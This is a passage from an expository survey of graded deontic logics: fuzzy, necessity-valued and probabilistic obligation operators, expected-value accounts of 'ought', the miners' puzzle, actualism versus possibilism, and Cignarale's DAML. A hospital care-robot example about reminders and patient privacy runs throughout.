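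The difference affects what the robot does when it has several patients. Suppose it has reminded Anna and needs to stop an automatic message that would share her private information with the nurse for no good reason. It has failed to remind Ben and needs to tell the nurse about him. It has time for only one of these tasks, and the hospital's values are the same for both patients. After renormalisation both duties have degree 1, so the robot can't use the degrees to put Ben first. On the original scale, the duty to tell the nurse about Ben has degree 0.5 and the duty to stop Anna's message has degree 0.2, so Ben comes first. But on the original scale, a robot that has already made several mistakes may have only poor options left, separated by small differences. If the designer has told it to ignore duties below 0.3, it may ignore all of them.

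Renormalisation also makes it hard to represent the two shipwrecks, where the dangerous rescue was supposed to be obligatory to a lower degree than the easy one. Suppose that in each case you can either rescue the people or leave them, and that the easy rescue is worth 10 points, the dangerous one 6, and leaving them 0. After renormalisation, the better option in each case gets 1 and the worse one 0, so both rescues are obligatory to degree 1. SDLD can give the dangerous rescue a lower degree only if there are further outcomes to compare it with, such as sending a lifeboat without going yourself.

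According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Peterson's *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, Peterson separates an act's degree of rightness from its *strength*, the amount of value at stake, and multiplies the two to get its moral force. We can apply this to the robot by treating the gap between the best and worst remaining outcomes as the value at stake. The duty to tell the nurse about Ben then has a force of 1 × 5 = 5, and the duty to protect Anna's privacy has a force of 1 × 2 = 2. This is the same ratio as 0.5 to 0.2, because multiplying a renormalised degree by the gap within the condition always gives the number of points lost.

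The review questions whether the degree contributes much to this product. In its example, Aaron can either console a child who has dropped her ice cream or walk on and save one of two drowning swimmers. Consoling the child may be right to a high degree, and saving one swimmer to a lower degree because it means leaving the other. Yet nearly everyone would say that he should save a swimmer, because so much more is at stake. In the case of Anna and Ben, the renormalised degrees are equal, so only strength decides between them. A designer who uses SDLD's conditional degrees to choose between situations should therefore store the gap in value with each degree.

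## Treating degrees as truth values or as certainty about norms

The degrees in SDLD come from the values of outcomes, but a sentence such as O(r) > 0.3 is still either true or false. Many-valued logic, or fuzzy logic, gives sentences a degree of truth, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Some logicians keep every obligation either true or false and use many-valued logic for an extra operator that expresses how important or how probable the norm is. Others let the obligation itself be partly true, so that "the robot ought to remind her" might have a truth value of 0.7.

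### Calculating with partial truth

Suppose that "the dose is late" is true to degree 0.7 and "the patient is drowsy" to degree 0.6. Two standard logics, which take their names from Kurt Gödel and Jan Łukasiewicz, calculate the truth of compound sentences differently:

| Compound | Gödel | a = 0.7, b = 0.6 | Łukasiewicz | a = 0.7, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | the smaller value | 0.6 | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | 0.3 |
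| if a, then b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.6 | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise 1 − a + b | 0.9 |
| not a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 − a | 0.3 |

Gödel's operations only compare values, so an ordinal scale is enough for them. Łukasiewicz's operations add and subtract values, so the sizes of the differences must also be meaningful. His conjunction adds up each claim's shortfall from full truth. Ten claims that are each 0.9 true have a total shortfall of 1, so their conjunction is completely false, while Gödel's conjunction gives 0.9. However, Gödel's implication can change sharply when its inputs barely change. If a is 0.7 and b drops from 0.7 to 0.69, "if a, then b" falls from 1 to 0.69, whereas Łukasiewicz's version falls only to 0.99. A robot that gets its values from noisy sensors would be safer with Łukasiewicz's implication.

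The right conjunction also depends on what the designer wants. Ruspini (1991), in *Truth as Utility*, points out that taking the smaller value sets a minimum standard for each goal. Multiplying the values, a third common choice, lets more of one goal make up for less of another.

Under both implications, "if a, then b" is fully true exactly when b is at least as true as a. Logicians use this to put numbers into formulas by adding truth constants, which are symbols such as **0.7** that always have the same value, in this case 0.7. The formula **0.7** → p is fully true exactly when p is true to at least degree 0.7, and p → **0.7** is fully true exactly when p is true to at most degree 0.7.

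### Grading norms from outside

Dellunde and Godo, in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, built two logics that add a layer on top of SDL without changing it. They had in mind software agents that belong to several institutions with contradictory norms. Designers can't feasibly check such norms for every possible conflict in advance, so the agents have to resolve conflicts as they arise, and information about which norms matter more could help.

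The first logic is necessity-valued standard deontic logic (NSDL). Its lower layer consists of the ordinary formulas of SDL. The upper layer adds an operator N, which applies only to formulas in which every propositional variable is inside the scope of an O, so N(Or) is a formula but N(r) is not. Gödel's connectives combine these N-formulas and truth constants into longer formulas. For example, **0.7** → N(Or) means that the norm about reminding has a degree of at least 0.7, and N(O¬t) → N(Or) means that it ranks at least as high as the norm about not telling the nurse.

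A model of NSDL is an SDL model with a necessity measure. The measure assigns a number to each set of worlds, and the overlap of two sets gets the smaller of their numbers. N(Or) is the number assigned to the set of worlds where *Or* is true, which can differ from the set where the robot reminds the patient. In SDL different worlds can have different ideals, so we can think of each world as a candidate version of the hospital's code. If there are finitely many worlds, the measure amounts to scoring each version from 0 to 1, with at least one scoring 1. The degree of a norm is then 1 minus the highest score among the versions that lack it.

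| Version of the code | What it makes obligatory | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | reminding the patient, not telling the nurse | 1 | 0.5 |
| u2 | reminding the patient | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| u3 | not reminding the patient | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only u3 lacks Or, and its score is 0.2, so N(Or) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The highest-scoring version without O¬t is u2, with 0.6, so N(O¬t) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two norms together also get 0.4. The calculation has the same form as in SDLD, except that the scores belong to codes rather than outcomes.

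NSDL takes over the axioms of SDL for the lower layer and those of Gödel logic for the upper one. Four axioms describe N, where φ and ψ are any formulas it can apply to:

- **Distribution:** N(φ → ψ) → (Nφ → Nψ)
- **Conjunction:** N(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (Nφ ∧ Nψ)
- **Consistency:** ¬N(⊥)
- **Theorems:** Nφ, whenever φ is a theorem of SDL

The second logic, PSDL, replaces N with a probability operator P. With the probabilities in the table, P(Or) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Instead of the conjunction axiom, PSDL has the rule that the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of both. It uses Łukasiewicz's connectives because they can express addition and subtraction, which Gödel's cannot.

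Both logics are conservative extensions of SDL, meaning that they prove exactly the same SDL formulas as SDL itself. They therefore inherit its paradoxes, including Chisholm's. Dellunde and Godo knew this and chose SDL only as a simple test case. They planned to add the same layer to other deontic logics, including ones with conditional obligation.

### Why the axioms are sufficient

A logic is complete if it can prove everything that holds in all its models. For NSDL, the proof reduces the question to Gödel logic, for which logicians already had the answer:

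1. Replace every formula Nφ with a new propositional variable, and add the axioms about N as premises about these variables. An NSDL proof then becomes a proof in Gödel logic.
2. Suppose NSDL cannot prove some formula of the upper layer. Gödel logic cannot prove its translation either. Since Gödel logic is complete, some assignment of values makes all the premises fully true and the formula less than fully true.
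3. Take a model of SDL in which only the theorems are true in every world. Give the set of worlds where φ holds the value that the assignment gave to the variable for Nφ.
4. This is a necessity measure. Two formulas that hold in the same worlds are provably equivalent, so the distribution and theorem axioms give them the same value, and the conjunction axiom gives an overlap the smaller value. The result is a model of NSDL in which the unprovable formula is not fully true.

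PSDL has a slightly weaker property. If a norm has a probability of at least 0.7 in every model of the premises, PSDL can prove every lower bound below 0.7, but perhaps not 0.7 itself. A program can still prove a bound as close to 0.7 as its user needs.

### What happens to conflicting norms

Axiom D makes Op ∧ O¬p a contradiction in SDL, which limits how far the graded layer can represent conflicts. In NSDL the argument takes three steps:

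1. N(Op ∧ O¬p) has the same value as N(⊥), because SDL proves the two formulas inside equivalent.
2. N(⊥) is 0, by the consistency axiom.
3. The smaller of N(Op) and N(O¬p) is therefore 0, by the conjunction axiom.

At most one of two opposed obligations can therefore have a positive degree. A hospital can't tell an NSDL robot that reminding the patient is obligatory to degree 0.8 and that letting her sleep without a reminder is obligatory to degree 0.3. In PSDL both degrees can be positive, but since no world contains both obligations, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The table's values of 0.8 for Or and 0.2 for O¬r are allowed, but they describe doubt about which norm is in force, and someone who has made two incompatible promises may have no such doubt.

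This fits badly with the aim of using degrees to resolve conflicts, as Dellunde and Godo's example shows. A company has a rule that premium customers ought to get a discount and a more important rule that customers who place special orders ought not to. John is a premium customer who has placed a special order. If the rules have degrees of 0.4 and 0.7, then N(O discount) is at least 0.4 and N(O¬discount) is at least 0.7, so by the conjunction axiom N(⊥) is at least 0.4. But the consistency axiom requires N(⊥) to be 0, so the premises have no model and imply everything.

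The paper relies on an additional rule, which accepts only conclusions with a degree higher than the highest degree to which the premises imply a contradiction. If the premises imply a contradiction to degree 0.4, the rule sensibly accepts "John ought not to get the discount", which has degree 0.7, and rejects the opposite conclusion. However, premises that imply everything also imply a contradiction to degree 1. No conclusion can have a higher degree, so the rule accepts nothing in NSDL as it stands.

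The obvious repair is to drop the consistency axiom and let N(⊥) measure how inconsistent the premises are. N(⊥) is then 0.4 and the rule works as intended, but this also cancels every norm with a degree of 0.4 or less, including norms unrelated to the conflict. If a rule of degree 0.3 required the company to send John a receipt, the conflict over his discount would cancel that rule too.

The example for PSDL has a different problem. A disabled shopper is choosing between supermarkets A and B. Each ought to have an accessible entrance, and other customers ought not to park in the reserved spaces. The shopper compares PO(accessible entrance and no wrongful parking) for the two supermarkets and goes to the one with the higher value. Dellunde and Godo describe this value as the probability that people comply with the norms, but in their semantics it is the probability that the norms exist. Since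 the same law binds both supermarkets, the values would be equal even if drivers at B ignored the signs every day. The shopper needs P(accessible entrance and no wrongful parking), which PSDL does not allow. *Probabilistic Deontic Logics* describes a richer language in which agents can assign probabilities to norms, to events, and to one another's uncertainty about the norms.

### Obligations that are partly true

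Ausín and Peña (2012), in *Soft Deontic Logic*, reject the assumption that every sentence is either completely true or completely false. Their main argument is from proportionality, the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. An all-or-nothing law violates this principle because it has to draw a sharp line somewhere, and can make an abortion perfectly lawful on the 90th day after conception and a serious crime on the 91st. They want a logic in which the degree to which an act is forbidden changes gradually with the facts.

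On their view, an act is permitted to the extent that refraining from it is not obligatory, so it can be partly permitted and partly forbidden. This requires a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Their logic also has a stronger negation, "not at all", which still excludes contradictions. A duty that grows with the delay makes most sense for the care robot if the robot's response can grow too. The robot might turn on a light when the dose is ninety minutes late, sound a chime after three hours and speak to the patient after six.

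Ausín and Peña also hold that if A is the case, the duty to do B-if-A implies the duty to do B. Once the robot has failed to remind the patient, the norm O(¬r → t) therefore implies Ot. Since they also reject weakening, this norm no longer follows from Or, as it did in SDL, so it is not redundant. It is harder to accept their principle that an obligation to do one thing or another exists only to the extent that at least one of the two is itself obligatory. If the robot ought to call either the nurse or the doctor, and it does not matter which, this principle implies that at least one of the two calls is obligatory in its own right.

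A norm's degree can also depend on how people behave. Nickles (2007), in *Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence*, starts from expectations about agents whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Some expectations are adaptive and only predict behaviour, while others are normative and prescribe it. Between these he allows "soft norms", which automatically weaken when agents act against them, and he measures agents' adherence to norms by how far they deviate. This is useful for a robot that has to learn which of a ward's written rules the staff actually treat as binding. It is dangerous as a measure of what the staff *ought* to do. If doctors often skip washing their hands, a robot that weakened the norm accordingly would stop reminding them when they most needed reminders.

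### A fuzzy obligation operator

Ausín and Peña don't define obligation by ideal worlds, but most fuzzy modal logics keep possible worlds and let both parts of SDL's definition have degrees. Let R(w) be how ideal a world w is, and let p(w) be how true p is there. The degree of Op is then

O(p) = the lowest value of R(w) → p(w) in any world w.

In the care-robot example, we can use the normalised values 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 as degrees of ideality. The robot either reminds the patient or does not, so r is completely true in w1 and w2 and completely false in w3 and w4. With Łukasiewicz's implication, a world where r is false contributes 1 − R(w), which is 0.5 for w3 and 1 for w4. So O(r) = 0.5, and the same calculation gives O(¬t) = 0.2, which are the same degrees as in SDLD.

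Gödel's implication gives 0 for both. Since 0.5 → 0 is 0 in his logic, a single slightly ideal world without a reminder removes the duty completely. When p is either true or false, an obligation in this version can only have degree 1 or 0, so a designer who wants degrees of obligation for ordinary acts has good reason to prefer Łukasiewicz's version.

### How axiom K fails

Łukasiewicz's version has a cost too, because it does not guarantee axiom K, the step from O(p → q) and Op to Oq. Khan, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On Łukasiewicz Topological Semantics*, give a small example in which it fails. Seen from world w, w itself is fully ideal and another world, v, is half ideal:

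| Formula | Truth at w (ideality 1) | Truth at v (ideality 0.5) | Degree of obligation at w |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| p → q | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At v, p is half true and v is half ideal, so 0.5 → 0.5 is 1 and p is fully obligatory. The formula p → q is also half true at v, so it is fully obligatory too. But q is completely false at v, so it is obligatory only to degree 0.5 → 0 = 0.5. Both premises of the inference are fully true and its conclusion is half true, so K has a value of 0.5.

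This happens because shortfalls add up in Łukasiewicz logic. A half-ideal world can fall short of each requirement by 0.5 while the requirement remains fully obligatory. If p and p → q each fall short by 0.5 in that world, q can fall short by 1. With these two premises, the degree of Oq can't be lower than 0.5, but longer arguments can lower the degree further. If p, p → q and q → s are all fully obligatory, the degree of Os can be as low as one third.

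K holds if every world is either ideal or not, or if every basic sentence is either true or false. The care robot's r and t are each either true or false, so the problem arises only when a designer adds a vague sentence like "the dose is late". K also holds in Gödel's version, where using the same allowance twice has no further effect, but ordinary obligations lose their degrees in that version.

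Khan and colleagues restore K differently, by replacing the relation between worlds with a fuzzy version of topology, the mathematics of neighbourhoods and boundaries. Their system suits necessity but not obligation, because it also makes □p → p valid, where □ means "necessarily". If □ meant "ought", this formula would imply that everyone always does their duty. A designer who wants graded ideals, vague sentences and K can instead use SDLD's technique of setting a separate all-or-nothing standard for each level.

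### Fermüller's framework

Because so many combinations are possible, Fermüller argues against studying graded deontic logics one at a time. His project is meant to produce a common framework in which a logician chooses how to compare the goodness of worlds or propositions, how goodness relates to truth, and which many-valued logic to use, and then obtains a matching proof system. His outline does not yet contain a finished logic, and he announces only preliminary results on combining many people's graded judgements, a subject he had already addressed in *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics*.

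To avoid picking the connectives arbitrarily, Fermüller wants to derive them from games. His model is a game that Robin Giles published in 1974, in which making an assertion is like placing a bet. Whoever asserts a basic sentence pays one euro if a test of it fails. If the sentence is 0.7 true, the expected loss is 30 cents. Asserting "if a, then b" commits you to asserting b if your opponent asserts a. With a at 0.7 and b at 0.6, you can expect to pay 40 cents on b and receive 30 cents on a, a net loss of 10 cents. Subtracting 0.10 from 1 gives 0.9, the same value as Łukasiewicz's implication. If b were truer than a, your opponent would expect to lose money by asserting a and would decline, so your expected loss would be 0 and the implication would be fully true.

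The formula thus follows from rules about what speakers commit themselves to. Fermüller plans to add possible worlds, ranked by goodness, to the game. The hard part will be finding a rule for "ought" as natural as the one for "if", because it is less clear what someone who asserts an obligation should have to pay for.

Fermüller's project also uses choice logics, which add preferences to classical logic. Freiman and Bernreiter explain in *Validity in Choice Logics* that the characteristic connective of these logics means "F or G, but preferably F". Freiman has joined the project, which will use these logics to study how well a situation can still be resolved, given a set of norms. For the care robot, a designer could write "remind her without telling the nurse; or else remind her; or else tell the nurse". World w1 satisfies the first option, w2 the second and w3 the third, while w4 satisfies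 none. This gives the same order as the original table without any numbers, and it ranks w2 above w3, which Parent's rules left open. However, the designer has to write that preference in by hand, because it does not follow from the three norms.

### Vagueness is not importance

A critic can accept this mathematics and still object that degrees of truth should not be used to represent degrees of obligation. Degrees of truth suit vague sentences like "the dose is late", but a minor duty need not be vague. Suppose that "the robot ought to be polite" gets a truth value of 0.1 because politeness matters little. In Łukasiewicz logic its negation then has a value of 0.9, so it is almost completely true that the robot has no duty to be polite. That is wrong, since the robot ought to be polite whenever nothing more important is at stake. The FWF summary of Fermüller's project likewise mentions the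 weights of norms separately from vagueness and uncertainty.

Fermüller's approach suggests a reply. Lluís Godo, Francesc Esteva and Petr Hájek had treated "probably" as an operator with degrees. On their account, "it will rain tomorrow" may be simply true or false, but "it will probably rain tomorrow" becomes truer as rain becomes more probable, so rain itself need not be vague. In the same way, a logician can let the truth of "it ought to be the case that p" rise with the goodness of p. The number then measures goodness, and the logic handles it as a truth value. Ruspini defends a similar idea for problem-solving programs. He interprets the desirability of an outcome as the truth value of "this solution is satisfactory", and insists that he isn't confusing truth with convenience.

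The reply succeeds for goodness and satisfaction, but not for importance. Ruspini himself warns that his degrees measure how well an outcome meets a single constraint, not how important that constraint is compared with others. A robot can satisfy a trivial norm perfectly and a vital one poorly. The reply handles the politeness example only if 0.1 measures how good politeness is, rather than the norm's weight as originally intended. If 0.1 is still read as a weight, the negation still gets the wrong value.

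Psychological evidence also supports degrees of strength more than degrees of truth. In the four studies in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, people consistently ranked expressions of prohibition in the same order, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable", which was weaker than "forbidden". But someone who thinks that whispering in a library is merely frowned upon can regard the sentence "Whispering in a library is frowned upon" as completely true.

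A care robot should therefore store the degree of truth and the norm's weight separately, even if it later multiplies them to decide what to do first. Suppose that "the heart pill was missed" is 0.4 true because the pill is ninety minutes late, and the norm about heart pills has a weight of 10. The patient has also definitely missed a painkiller, and the norm about painkillers has a weight of 4. Both products are 4 (0.4 × 10 and 1 × 4). But as the hours pass, the first will rise to 10 while the second stays at 4, and a robot that had stored only the products could not predict this.

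## Using expected value to set obligations

So far, probabilities have only measured doubt about which norms are in force. But an agent can know its norms and still not know what its actions will lead to, like the doctor choosing between one safe treatment and two risky ones. The linguist Daniel Lassiter has proposed that the meaning of "ought" combines the value of the possible outcomes with their probability.

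Let d(w) again be the deontic value of world w, and let P(w|p) be the probability of w given that p is true. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, gives Lassiter's formula for the expected value of a proposition, which in this notation is

E(p) = Σ d(w) × P(w|p),

where the sum runs over the worlds in which p is true. E(p) is therefore the average value of the p-worlds, and likelier worlds count for more.

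### The linguistic evidence

Lassiter (2011), in *Measurement and Modality*, argues that English modal expressions work like gradable ones such as "tall". He argues mainly against the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory, which treats modals as statements about all or some of a set of possible worlds, much as SDL treats Op.

"Ought", unlike "tall", has no comparative form, so Lassiter studies its structure indirectly in his 2017 book. In a passage that Corfield quotes in *Lassiter, Graded Modality*, he plans to start from modals that clearly have degrees, such as "likely", "certain" and "good", and to infer the hidden structure of the others from their logical relations with these. The argument depends on how strongly "good" and "ought" are linked, since goodness can have degrees even if obligation does not.

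Sentences with "or" give better evidence that the value of uncertain outcomes is an average. "It will rain or snow" is at least as likely as "it will rain", but "the robot reminds her or knocks her over" is not at least as good as "the robot reminds her". In *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning*, Lassiter compares such judgements of value with the adjective "hot". A mixture of hot and cold water has a temperature between the two, and the average value of two outcomes likewise lies between their values. He concludes that words like "likely" express probability and words like "ought" express expected value.

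Kaufmann (2026) discusses another contrast, which the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou pointed out. It is natural to say that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to, and odd to say that she has to but that it's not true that she ought to. This suggests that "ought" and "have to" express weaker and stronger degrees of the same thing, but it does not show that the degrees are averages.

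A threshold can be used to derive obligations from expected values. On one version of the theory, p ought to be the case if E(p) is significantly higher than the expected value of the relevant alternatives taken together. Ordinary speakers can leave "significantly" vague, but a designer has to choose a number for the threshold.

### The miners' puzzle

Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and you have no idea which. Flood water is coming, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the right one, all ten live, and if you block the wrong one, all ten die. If you block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and kills only one miner. Derek Parfit discussed the case in 1988 and credited it to Donald Regan. Most of the current debate follows *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010).

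Blocking either shaft saves (10 + 0)/2 = 5 miners on average, and blocking neither saves 9, so you ought to block neither. If you learn that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10, blocking B saves 0 and blocking neither saves 9, so you ought to block A.

A semantics of best worlds gives the wrong result. In every best world, you block the shaft the miners are in, which saves all ten, so the Hansson–Lewis clause implies that you ought to block a shaft. The ranking of worlds is correct, but you can't choose a world. You can choose to block A or B, and either choice might lead to one of the best worlds or one of the worst.

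The same case also produces a puzzle about conditionals. Four claims all sound right:

1. You ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, you ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, you ought to block B.
4. They are in A or in B.

Claims 2 to 4 seem to imply that you ought to block A or you ought to block B, which contradicts claim 1. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject modus ponens as a general rule but try to preserve most of its everyday uses. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that one can solve the puzzle without rejecting modus ponens. The debate continues, and Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, offers a more recent account of how "ought" depends on information. A designer who uses the two-place operator doesn't need to wait for the debate to be settled, because O(block A | miners in A) does not imply O(block A), just as O(t|¬r) did not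 imply Ot after the robot's lapse. The condition should include only facts the agent knows.

Wolfgang Schwarz considers a repair that still defines obligations by the best worlds, but ranks each world by the expected value of the act you perform in it. A world where you block A and save everyone then scores 5, the expected value of blocking A given your information, and a world where you block neither shaft scores 9. In all the best worlds you block neither, which is the right answer. The miners' puzzle therefore shows that obligations depend on probabilities, but it doesn't show, as Lassiter thinks it does, that the value of a *proposition* is an average.

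The computer scientist Judea Pearl had made the more general point in 1993, in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*. He argued that to confirm that you ought to do A given C, you need to know how desirable the possible worlds are and how likely you are to reach each of them after choosing A. He blamed the failures of deontic logic on attempts to capture "ought" with a single operator, without connecting it to belief, action and causation.

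### How reliable is the robot?

Suppose the care robot's four outcomes are equally likely. It tells the nurse in w2 and w3, whose average value is (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, and stays silent in w1 and w4, whose average value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Expected value therefore implies that it ought to tell the nurse, whereas the best world, w1, implied that it ought not to.

The robot's obligations depend on the threshold for "significantly higher". The average of all four outcomes is 5.75. Telling the nurse has an average of 6.5, which is 0.75 points higher, and reminding the patient has an average of 9, which is 3.25 points higher. If the threshold is half a point, the robot ought to do both. If it is one point, the robot ought to remind the patient but has no duty either way about telling the nurse.

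Equal probabilities are a strange assumption for a robot whose job is to remind people. Let q be the probability that the robot reminds the patient, whether or not it tells the nurse. Telling the nurse then has an expected value of 8q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 3q, and silence has an expected value of 10q. Silence has the higher expected value when 10q > 5 + 3q, so when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

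| Chance of a reminder (q) | Value of telling | Value of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | telling |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | telling |
| 5/7 | 7.14 | 7.14 | tie |
| 0.9 | 7.7 | 9 | silence |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | silence |

The words "whether or not it tells the nurse" matter because P(w|p) measures what p is evidence for, not what p causes. Suppose the loudspeaker works half the time, and that in the past the robot has mostly told the nurse when it was broken. The robot's log shows that it reminded the patient on 20 per cent of the days when it told the nurse and on 90 per cent of the days when it did not. Lassiter's formula then favours silence, giving it 10 × 0.9 = 9 against 5 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.6 for telling. But telling the nurse or staying silent has no effect on whether the loudspeaker works. If the robot doesn't know whether the loudspeaker works today, the chance of a reminder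 is 0.5 either way, and telling is better by 6.5 to 5. A designer should therefore use the probabilities that would result from each choice, as Pearl recommended.

### Actualism and possibilism

The reason q is low matters. The loudspeaker may be unreliable, or the robot may be able to remind the patient but not do it. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the second kind of failure should affect an agent's duties.

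*Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) introduces the dispute between possibilists and actualists with a case by Michael Zimmerman. A man is invited to the wedding of a former girlfriend. It would be best if he accepted and behaved himself, worse if he declined, and worst if he accepted and misbehaved. He could easily behave himself at the wedding, but he would in fact misbehave if he went. Possibilists judge an act by the best outcome the agent could bring about by a course of action that includes it, so they think he ought to accept. Actualists judge an act by what would in fact happen if the agent did it, so they deny that he ought to accept. The standard forms of consequentialism are actualist.

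If the robot could remind the patient but won't, its situation is similar. Possibilists would say it should stay silent, because w1 is within its power, while actualists would say it should tell the nurse, because w3 is better than w4. The Hansson–Lewis clause and SDLD both give the possibilist answer, since they depend only on the best worlds in which something is true or false. Calculating q from the robot's track record gives the actualist answer.

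*Deontic modality based on preference* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2014) defines obligation much as actualism does, but without probabilities. It compares two worlds, the one most like the actual world where p is true and the one most like it where p is false, and p is obligatory if the first has a higher value. If the robot in fact does nothing, the actual world is w4. The most similar world in which it tells the nurse is w3, which has a higher value, so it ought to tell her. If the robot in fact reminds the patient and keeps quiet, the actual world is w1. Telling the nurse would lead to w2, which has a lower value, so it ought not to tell her.

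Actualism has the awkward consequence that the man ought to accept *and* behave, since that is the best thing he can do, yet it is not the case that he ought to accept. Actualists must therefore reject SDL's theorem that an obligation to do two things implies an obligation to do each. Actualism also seems to let people escape duties by being unreliable. A robot disposed not to give reminders would be right to break the patient's confidentiality every time. But possibilism can be reckless. It would have the same robot keep quiet because the robot could then give a reminder, even though it wouldn't give one and the patient would miss her pill.

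For a designer, the best answer depends on who controls the reminder. If the robot is choosing both acts now, it should choose w1 and, as with conditional duties, ignore any prediction of its own choice. The robot can't control a loudspeaker failure, so even a possibilist can include the chance of one in q. An engineer deciding whether to install an automatic message to the nurse can't make the robot's later choices, so the engineer should use the measured failure rate, whatever the cause of the failures.

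### Deontic Action Model Logic

Cignarale has built a formal system, the Deontic Action Model Logic or DAML, on Lassiter's idea. The FWF project that supports Fermüller's work also funded this one. Its obligations apply to actions, not to propositions, and it determines them in five steps:

1. A *graded Kripke model* contains possible worlds, a whole number for the desirability of each, and a relation for each agent that links the worlds it cannot tell apart.
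2. A *decision point* lists at least two actions open to one agent. Each action has a precondition, which also describes its possible results. The precondition of blocking shaft A is that the miners are in A and ten live, or are in B and none do.
3. An *update* applies each action to the model. It keeps the worlds that meet the action's precondition and leaves their values unchanged.
4. The expected value of an action is the plain average of the values of the worlds that the agent considers possible after the update.
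5. An *expectation atom*, written e with the name of an action, is true if no other action at the decision point has a higher expected value.

The formula O(α|φ) means that the agent ought to perform α under condition φ. It is true if α's precondition holds, φ is true after α, and α's expectation atom is true.

The miners' model has six worlds, one for each combination of the shaft the miners are in and the number of survivors (10, 9 or 0). Blocking either shaft leaves one world with ten survivors and one with none, an average of 5. Blocking neither leaves two worlds with nine survivors each, an average of 9, so it is the only obligatory action. In the care robot's model, telling the nurse leaves w2 and w3, with an average of 6.5, while staying silent leaves w1 and w4, with an average of 5. The robot therefore ought to tell her.

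The condition φ must be true after the action, but the comparison also includes worlds where φ is false. The hospital's norm that the robot ought not to tell the nurse if it reminds the patient is therefore false in this model, because silence still has the lower average. The norm becomes true only after the robot learns that it will remind the patient. This removes w3 and w4 from the model, leaving silence with 10 points and telling the nurse with 8.

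A further difficulty is that the clause requires an action's precondition to be true in the world where one evaluates the obligation. In the miners' model, the precondition of blocking neither shaft is true only in the worlds with nine survivors. Read literally, the clause therefore makes this obligation true only in worlds where it is fulfilled, so nobody could ever violate it. Cignarale regards the worlds as simulations that an agent runs before deciding, and treats obligations as true or false throughout the model. To match this reading, the clause should require only that the precondition be true in some world the agent considers possible.

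DAML adds the following axioms to those of an existing logic of knowledge and action, where K means "the agent knows that" and pre(α) is the precondition of α:

- At least one expectation atom is true.
- e_α → K e_α. If an action has the highest expected value, the agent knows it.
- O(α|p) ↔ pre(α) ∧ p ∧ e_α, for any basic sentence p.
- O(α|φ ∧ ψ) ↔ O(α|φ) ∧ O(α|ψ)
- O(α|¬φ) ↔ pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α|φ)
- O(α|Kφ) ↔ K O(α|φ)

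Two more axioms deal with sequences of actions. The axioms other than the first two let one replace any formula about obligation, step by step, with one that does not mention obligation. The completeness proof uses this to reduce DAML to the older logic, which logicians already knew to be complete.

But the axiom for ¬φ mistakenly omits e_α. If φ is a contradiction, no action makes it true, so O(α|⊥) is false and ¬O(α|⊥) is true. The axiom then implies O(α|⊤) whenever α's precondition holds. Every action that can be performed would be obligatory, including blocking shaft A. Replacing the right-hand side with pre(α) ∧ e_α ∧ ¬O(α|φ) solves the problem, and the step-by-step reduction still works.

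In Cignarale's second example, a drug cures a patient almost 100 per cent of the time unless he is allergic to it, in which case it does nothing. A second drug works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. Alice chooses the drug and doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so for her the first drug has an expected value of (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that he is allergic. If she tells Alice, the first drug's expected value drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought to tell her.

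The logic gets this result only because the formula's condition requires Alice to know about the allergy, not because of the value of telling her. From Bethany's point of view, the patient will receive either the useless drug or the one that works 40 per cent of the time. DAML gives these two possibilities equal weight whatever Bethany does, so telling Alice and keeping quiet both have an expected value of 20. If Bethany could predict that Alice will do what she ought to do, telling her would have an expected value of 40 and keeping quiet 0. A care robot deciding whether to share information needs to make this kind of prediction.

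DAML's most serious limitation is that it treats all worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale plans to add probabilities. Until then, a designer can represent some probabilities by copying worlds. For example, nine copies of w1 and one of w4 give silence an expected value of 9, as in the table for q = 0.9. DAML also assumes that all agents share the same values and act one at a time. If two actions tie for the best average, both count as obligatory.

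### What an agent knows and believes

Logicians who study agency had already combined obligation with the values of outcomes. "Stit" logics (short for "seeing to it that") represent time as a branching tree, and each complete path through the tree is a history. An action narrows the histories that can still happen. In John Horty's version, each history has a value, and one action is better than another if its histories are better. An agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action results in p.

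Horty found three puzzles for this approach, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, retell. Someone hides a coin, and an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet always wins €10 and a wrong one nothing, while the reward for refraining varies:

| Reward for refraining | What Horty's original logic implies, once it includes knowledge |
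|---|---|
| €5 | The agent knows that it ought to bet. |
| €10 | The agent does not know that it ought to refrain. |
| €0 | The agent knows that it ought to win, but has no way of knowing how. |

The first result arises for the same reason as the wrong advice about the miners. Whichever way the coin lies, the best action is a bet, so the agent knows that it ought to bet, though it doesn't know which side to bet on.

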